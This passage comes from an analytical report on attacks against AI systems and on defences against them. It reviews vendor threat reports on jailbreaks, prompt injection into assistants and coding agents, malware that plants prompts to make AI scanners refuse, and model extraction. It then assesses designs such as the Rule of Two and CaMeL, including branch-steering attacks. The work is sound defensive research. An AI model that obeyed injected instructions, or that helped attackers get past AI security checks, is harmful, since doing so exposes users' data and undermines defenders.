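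The same incident also seems to appear in Google's reports under another name. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware called QUIETVAULT, which stole GitHub and npm tokens, used AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more secrets, and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. This description closely matches the Nx malware. The same report covers LAMEHUG under the name PROMPTSTEAL. Anyone adding up the cases in the two companies' reports would count both twice.

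### AI as a target in Google's reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes its findings on AI every few months. The reports describe cases and contain no overall count of attacks on AI systems, but they show what Google's analysts had and hadn't seen by the time each report was published.

The November 2025 report is almost entirely about attackers using AI, and all four of its key findings concern this. One is about people who jailbroke Gemini, getting past its safety rules by posing as students or as players in a hacking contest. They did this to get help with their attacks and did not hijack anyone else's assistant.

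In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had observed no direct attacks on leading models during 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups and influence campaigns it tracks. This evidence is useful but narrow, because it doesn't cover ordinary criminals or groups that Google doesn't track. An attack like EchoLeak, which works through an application's handling of email, might not count as a direct attack on the model.

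By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had published a report describing the software around AI models as a primary target. Its main evidence for this was TeamPCP's attacks and the malicious OpenClaw skills. But five of the report's six headline findings were about attackers' own use of AI.

The May report describes leading models as highly resilient to direct compromise, but its appendix lists jailbreaks in which attackers gave the model a false expert role to get past its safety rules. These statements are compatible only if "compromise" means something more serious than a jailbreak. Google sells one of these models, so an outside test is better evidence of resilience. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers eventually got through most defences.

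In *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published in September, Google Threat Intelligence Group made its first clear claim that thefts of companies' own AI assets were growing. According to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, Google saw more cases in the second quarter of 2026 of intruders targeting privately trained models, AI research, source code, prompts and skills. In one case, intruders broke into a healthcare organisation, took its AI models, AI research and drug research, and threatened to publish everything unless it paid. In another, intruders stole source code, prompts and secrets from an AI media tools company, then extorted it.

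These thefts are serious and show that criminals consider AI assets worth stealing, but the victims' AI systems may have worked normally throughout. An intruder who copies a model from a server has attacked the company's storage and could have taken any other valuable file the same way. Organisations also have more AI assets each year, so thefts of them would probably increase somewhat even if intruders stole indiscriminately.

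### Copied models and stolen access

Google has also reported growth in model extraction, or distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. The attacker needs only an ordinary account. The technique is not prompt injection, workflow abuse or a data-pipeline attack, because the original system keeps working as its owner intended.

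In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google attributed extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. It said these attempts don't usually put ordinary users at risk, because the model's developer bears the loss.

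The September report described a campaign of more than 100 million prompts, according to ITmedia. The people behind it spread the queries across thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide where the queries came from.

Each of these two cases is a single campaign that Google picked as an example, and one customer with enough accounts can produce any number of prompts, so the two cases don't show that extraction grew a thousandfold. Google says that extraction grew in both scale and sophistication in 2026. That is plausible, but only Google can see the traffic, and it decides which heavy users are copying its model.

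Theft of access to models is easier to confirm because more than one company has seen it. Google's February report describes attackers exploiting known flaws in open-source AI tools to steal users' keys, which then go on sale on a black market. CrowdStrike tested for this kind of theft by exposing cloud credentials in a public GitHub repository. In one case, someone tried to use them to run a Claude model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that by November 2026 Google was describing the resale of stolen access as a trend it called "LLMjacking".

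In August, CrowdStrike reported a campaign that abused companies' language models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. At that rate, automated software can quickly run up a bill. Like the number of prompts in an extraction campaign, this figure measures the size of one operation.

### Attacks on AI software

The evidence for attacks on the software around models consists mostly of well-documented incidents. CrowdStrike's February report adds two to the Nx, LiteLLM and Mastra compromises:

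- Langflow. Since April 2025, attackers have exploited a flaw in this workflow builder, registered as CVE-2025-3248, to run their own code, steal credentials and install malware. The operators of the Cerber ransomware used it to distribute hundreds of ransom notes. This doesn't mean hundreds of victims, because ransomware often leaves many copies of its note on one machine.
- A fake email server for agents. In the third quarter of 2025, someone published postmark-mcp, a copy of a legitimate MCP server that lets agents send email through the company Postmark. The copy also forwarded users' emails to the attacker. It needed no hidden instructions, because the server handled every message anyway.

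CrowdStrike's August report, which covers the first half of 2026, describes a faster pace. Besides the Mastra compromise, it reports that a criminal group it calls ALTERED SPIDER altered more than 300 software dependencies in one day to collect credentials. As with Mastra, a single break-in could produce a number that high.

Other percentages in the August press release have even less to do with attacks on AI. CrowdStrike found that 87% of the threats it identified in software registries involved npm. That share can help developers decide where to be careful, but it doesn't measure growth. Cloud crime, which rose 171%, includes password theft, cryptocurrency mining and theft of digital assets as well as abuse of language models. The release doesn't give separate figures for these, so abuse of models could have grown much faster or slower than the total.

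CrowdStrike also reports that "detection leads" set off by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. A lead is activity that analysts need to investigate, and it may turn out to be harmless. In the release, CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the agents belonged to attackers or to customers. A company that gives its programmers coding agents will generate more of these leads even without an attack, because the agents run more commands.

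*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) covers Google's September warning that the rapid adoption of these tools has significantly expanded supply-chain risks. The warning is about exposure, and the headline's "prime target" goes somewhat further.

Real attacks support the warning. ITmedia describes DUSTMAKER, malware from TeamPCP that hides a settings file in the project folders AI coding assistants read, to make the assistants run the attacker's commands. In November, Hindustan Times reported that attackers had used a similar method against cryptocurrency companies in the United States and Europe. Google linked those attacks to a North Korean group. The attackers changed a Claude Code settings file so that starting the program also downloaded a backdoor, malware that gives an intruder continuing access.

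The settings-file attack on Claude Code used the program's feature for running commands automatically, so the attackers didn't have to manipulate the model. However, they first needed a way to change files on the victim's computer. The attack is workflow abuse, and a company that counted only prompt injections would miss it.

### Injections aimed at security tools

When threat reports do describe criminals or spies using prompt injection, the target is often an AI system that checks for attacks. Three cases stand out:

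- A phishing email contained hidden text to confuse the AI system that sorts suspicious messages. CrowdStrike described this case in February 2026.
- FRUITSHELL, a program for controlling a compromised computer remotely, contained fixed prompts meant to get it past AI security software. Google had seen it in real operations by November 2025.
- DUSTMAKER included extreme prompts in the comments of its code. According to ITmedia, Google's analysts think the aim was to set off the safety rules of a model scanning the code, so that it would stop its analysis.

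Unlike the usual jailbreak, DUSTMAKER's trick is meant to make the model refuse, because a scanner can't report what is in a file if its model won't read it. Making a model quicker to refuse could therefore make the scanner easier to defeat, unless the scanner treats a refusal as a warning sign.

This use makes sense for an attacker because adding a few lines of text to malware takes almost no effort, and the malware works no worse if the injection fails. Stealing data through someone's assistant takes much more work.

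None of the three descriptions includes a success rate. CrowdStrike says such techniques haven't yet been shown to work consistently at scale. The hidden text that Unit 42 found in the scam advertisement was also aimed at an AI checker, and it also had no confirmed success.

### Which kinds of growth have good support

The best-supported growth is in attackers' own use of AI. CrowdStrike and Google both describe it with named groups and recovered malware, and Google's observations changed noticeably within a year. In February 2026, Google had no evidence that anyone was using autonomous agents in real attacks. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter in which an intruder's agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. In September, Google said it still hadn't seen fully autonomous attack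 pipelines used against real targets.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Hindustan Times says the report describes a program that found and exploited flaws without human involvement, which Google linked to activity against French websites. This is a real change in what attackers can do with their own agents, but it isn't evidence that they have become better at hijacking other people's.

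There is good evidence that known attacks on AI software have increased since the middle of 2025. The Nx, postmark-mcp, OpenClaw, LiteLLM and Mastra cases all involved real attackers, and several of the cases have accounts from more than one organisation. The rate of growth is much less certain, because researchers are looking harder, more companies use the software, and one group, TeamPCP, accounts for a series of the 2026 attacks. Arresting its members could reduce the count without making the software any safer.

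The evidence that model extraction and theft of AI assets are growing comes mainly from Google's own statements. I'd accept that both are growing but ignore the size of the increase.

The evidence is weakest for growth in successful prompt injections against working assistants. Published demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, and the 32% rise in injections on web pages may reflect more people trying. But the reports contain too few confirmed victims in any period to calculate a trend. The true number could be small, or companies could be missing attacks or choosing not to disclose them.

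### What a sound measure would need

The number of attacks a company reports is roughly

*C* = *N* × *r* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of AI systems it watches, *r* is the average number of attacks on each, and *d* is the share of attacks it detects. Most readers want to know whether *r* has changed, while a growth figure usually gives the change in *C*. If a company watches twice as many systems and improves its detection from 10% of attacks to 15%, its count triples even though each system faces exactly as many attacks as before.

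A sound measure would therefore be a rate, such as the number of injections per million messages that email assistants read. Suppose researchers find 40 injections in 10 million messages one year and 60 in 20 million the next. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 4 per million to 3.

Measuring growth also requires using the same detection method for each year. New filters find attacks that old ones missed, so researchers should keep samples of old messages and run the newest filter on both years' messages. Google's repeated scans of a public web archive come closest to this, because anyone can go back to an earlier edition of the archive. Google could make its reported 32% rise far more useful by publishing the number of cases and pages in each edition.

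The measure should follow an attack through its stages, because each stage answers a different question:

1. How many hostile instructions reached the system?
2. How many changed what the model did?
3. How many led to a completed action, such as a payment or a leaked file?
4. How many caused a loss that someone has confirmed?

A better model might reduce the second number while the first keeps rising. A single total would hide that, and a vendor could describe the same year as either a surge in attacks or a success for its defences.

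Publishers would also need to agree on what one incident is. The Nx compromise could reasonably count as one attack, 90 customers or more than 1,700 users, depending on the question. A shared register could give every campaign one identifier, so that QUIETVAULT and the Nx malware didn't become two entries. It would also have to record separately whether AI was the attacker's tool, the target or both.

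The hardest part is getting access to the data. AI companies and their customers hold the logs that show whether an agent followed a hostile instruction, and those logs often contain private messages. As a practical first step, a fixed panel of companies could let an independent body run the same detection software on their logs every few months and publish only the totals. The panel wouldn't represent every user of AI, and companies that volunteer are probably better protected than most. But it would measure the same systems the same way each time, so a rise in its figures would be much more likely to mean a rise in attacks.

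## What limits the damage when an injection succeeds?

When an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent can do. A developer can assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, and use ordinary software to limit which tools and data it can use. In published tests, the strictest designs blocked nearly all attacks but also kept agents from completing many ordinary tasks. These designs do worst on tasks where the agent must read outside text to learn what to do next.

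Account permissions aren't enough to limit the damage, because a hijacked assistant acts with the employee's own permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the injection.

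### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a short version of this idea. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The rule builds on Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property covers actions such as deleting a file as well as external communication.

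The company assistant has all three properties. The company could let it read email only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment without real data. Either change would make it much less useful as an email assistant, so the practical choice is probably to restrict sending. The assistant could still read everything, but it could send email only to approved recipients unless a person had checked the draft.

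Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session. For example, an agent could research a supplier on the web without access to company files, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens them. It must not get that ability back while the web text is still in its context window.

The rule's diagram marks any combination of two properties as "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That label is too strong, since Meta says that the rule targets the most serious consequences and that an injection can still put misinformation into an agent's answer. For example, an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and company files but can't send anything could still tell an employee that a supplier has changed banks, leading the employee to make a fraudulent payment.

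Applying the rule to one component at a time can also mislead a developer. Cline's issue-sorting job held few secrets, so it might have passed the rule even though it shared a cache with the release job.

### Simpler designs

The Rule of Two removes a whole capability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep more of an agent's capabilities but restrict how untrusted text can influence them. The table covers five of these designs. In the sixth, the agent writes a program before it reads any outside text. CaMeL is the best-known example of this design.

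| Design | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A support chatbot gives a customer a link to their last order | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The assistant emails today's calendar to a named manager | Change what the email says |
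| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The assistant finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department | Get a false invoice included |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | The assistant uses an address from an email that the planning model never sees | Supply the wrong address |
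| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words after turning them into a database query | A car dealer's chatbot quotes a price | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

These designs work best when the user's request already specifies the important details. In the calendar example, the user named the manager as the recipient, so an injection in a calendar entry can't redirect the email.

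Not all of these designs suit every product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues matched the designs to ten sample applications and found three that suited an email and calendar assistant. For a software engineering agent, they recommended only the dual-model design. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It combines the dual-model design with rules about where data may go. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to send a purchase order to the address in a supplier's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

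1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the latest email, extracts the address, fetches the purchase order and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the supplier's email as a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools.
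4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels "Sources" and "Readers". A value calculated from other values keeps track of their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a rule examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to open the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no step that opens it. An injection could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. The rule in the last step then has to catch the problem, for example by checking whether the person at that address is allowed to read the purchase order.

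The protection is therefore only as good as the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an email task in which the recipient's address comes from untrusted text and keeps its untrusted label, but the message is still sent because the rule requires only the subject and body to be trusted. A rule that blocked all untrusted recipients would be safer, but it would make the task fail.

CaMeL's rules can treat two emails differently because of where their contents came from, but a sandbox can't. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the system send private data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

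### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original tests on AgentDojo, stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In later tests with the model Qwen3-max, reported in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds, because CaMeL calls the models repeatedly to write and run its program.

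Li, Cao and Xiao compared CaMeL with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a large loss of ordinary task completion with CaMeL. It tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to each one. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it caused the largest such loss on four of the five models.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's results, because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for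 results it never sees. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at the result.

#### Attacks that pass between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tried 949 attack cases on each of the five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, while the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The researchers used no rules about labels, so these results come only from keeping outside text away from the planning models.

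All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planning model never received this text, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its plan.

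The researchers' fix gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter never puts a tool's output into the instruction channel. No attack in the benchmark succeeded after this change, and the change lowered completion of the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

#### What the separation leaves open

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trustworthy because the planning model needs them to write its program. A poisoned description from an outside MCP server could therefore influence the plan directly. This probably explains why, in *ToolFence*'s tests with Qwen3-max, such attacks still succeeded 12.3% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 38.1% without a defence.

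A plan can also contain harmful options. An agent that operates a computer screen needs a program with many branches, since it can't predict which buttons or messages will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker leads the agent down a dangerous branch already in its program, for example with a fake button. The attacker adds no new step, so a fixed plan doesn't prevent this.

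*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which checks the agent's web requests and MCP calls. It uses approved maps of websites to tell permitted operations from others on the same site. COBRA can't yet assess the meaning of free text, such as the body of a message, or restrict programs that act without using web requests or MCP calls.

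### What human approval catches

A person who sees each sensitive action before it happens can notice an unfamiliar recipient or an unexpected payment. Human approval also lets a company keep a capability that it would otherwise have to remove under the Rule of Two.

Requiring user approval limits the damage only if the user is asked to approve the harmful action. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that loaded automatically, so Copilot had no email to show the user. In the Cursor flaw, the command that ran the attacker's code looked like one the user had already approved. A user who reviews a draft reply can also miss a false account number, because it looks as ordinary as a correct one.

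Users also stop reading permission requests. Most are harmless and delay the task, so approving them quickly usually works out well. *ToolFence* states that users accept the vast majority of requests, though it gives no figure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its own rule can fail.

A high approval rate for an AI system's requests wouldn't prove that the people reviewing them are careless. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a person who reads every request carefully will approve 99.9% of them, and a person who reads nothing will approve 100%. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and measure how many of the harmful ones people approve. The test should run for weeks, because the habit of approving requests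 without reading them takes time to form.

Developers can make approval more useful by asking for it less often and showing more detail in each request. "Allow the assistant to send email?" gives the employee little to judge. The request is much easier to check if it also shows the recipient, the attachment and the fact that the address came from a supplier's message. CaMeL's labels already record where the address came from, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracking could make human checks more efficient.

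### Layers in Google Workspace

Commercial assistants usually combine several weaker protections. In April 2026, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, described how Google protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. There are four layers:

- Fixed rules require user confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses and limit which tools Gemini can use in sequence.
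- Classifiers look for signs of an injection.
- Other language models check for attacks, following instructions that Google keeps revising.
- Gemini itself has training to ignore commands in the data it reads.

The fixed rules are quick to change, so Google can block a newly reported attack with a configuration update while the slower retraining continues. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variations on them and uses separate sets for training and testing.

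These layers cover different parts of an attack. In a case like EchoLeak, a classifier might miss an email written as a business request, but a rule on web addresses could still stop the data from leaving. But the layers can share a weakness. The classifiers and Gemini both learn from variations on known attacks, so a new kind of wording might get past both.

Gavish says training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work. Google measures each defence by running simulated attacks with and without it, but the post gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is. The post describes prompt injection as a problem a company can't solve with a single fix.

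### When outside text has to decide the action

The hardest tasks to protect are those in which the user leaves the choice of action to somebody else's text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified:

- The request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user has typed.
- The request gives the action, but the agent has to look up details, such as the amount on a bill.
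- The request leaves the action open, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of the cases with an open action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. An attacker who can add an item to the to-do list doesn't need to override the user's request, because the user has asked the agent to follow the list.

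Filters don't reliably stop injections, because a malicious item can look just like a legitimate one. The PIGuard filter blocked the fixed attack completely, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 54.2% of cases with an open action and 17.3% of cases with a full specification.

Designs that restrict actions have the opposite problem, often blocking the task along with the attack. This rarely shows in AgentDojo because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such a change. Each also includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

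| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the permitted tools during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
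| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score therefore means little, because an agent that can't complete tasks is also hard to hijack. The tests used one well-known attack and mostly older models, so the attack rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. This kept the tests running but ruled out the safeguard that a cautious company would probably use for such tasks.

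#### Designs that let the plan change

Some newer systems try to let the agent change its plan without giving outside text full control. In Wen and colleagues' design, for example, the main agent can choose its next step using the fixed-format values that its isolated readers return. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without the defence. Because so few AgentDojo tasks require replanning, this result doesn't show how well the design would handle the tasks in *AgentDyn*.

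*ToolFence* starts with a list of permissions drawn from the user's request, which covers both the tools the agent may use and the inputs it may give them. For instance, the agent may pay only the account named in a bill that the user chose. If the agent later needs something that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether the task justifies it. In one of the paper's examples, a website emails the user a login code and tells the agent to fetch it, which the agent must do to finish the task.

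On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attack succeeded against this system, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by only two points. But attacks that spread their instructions over several records succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 35.2% against CaMeL and 76.3% without a defence. Such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task, so the reviewing model may approve it.

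AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues' system for checking whether an action depends on suspicious outside text, raised false alarms in 2.06–5.15% of harmless cases. But when an agent is asked to work through a to-do list, its legitimate actions depend on outside text as much as malicious ones do, so the system needs another way to decide whose instructions the agent should follow.

That decision often requires facts that aren't in the text. If a colleague's email lists five jobs for the assistant, the company can check that the colleague sent it, limit the jobs to actions the colleague could request directly, and ask the employee to approve the list before the assistant starts. These measures don't help if the colleague has pasted in a stranger's request without noticing what it contains.

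If no design is good enough for a task, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies not to use a language model for it. For the overnight payments, the model could still read the invoices while ordinary software made the payments using only the approved supplier record.
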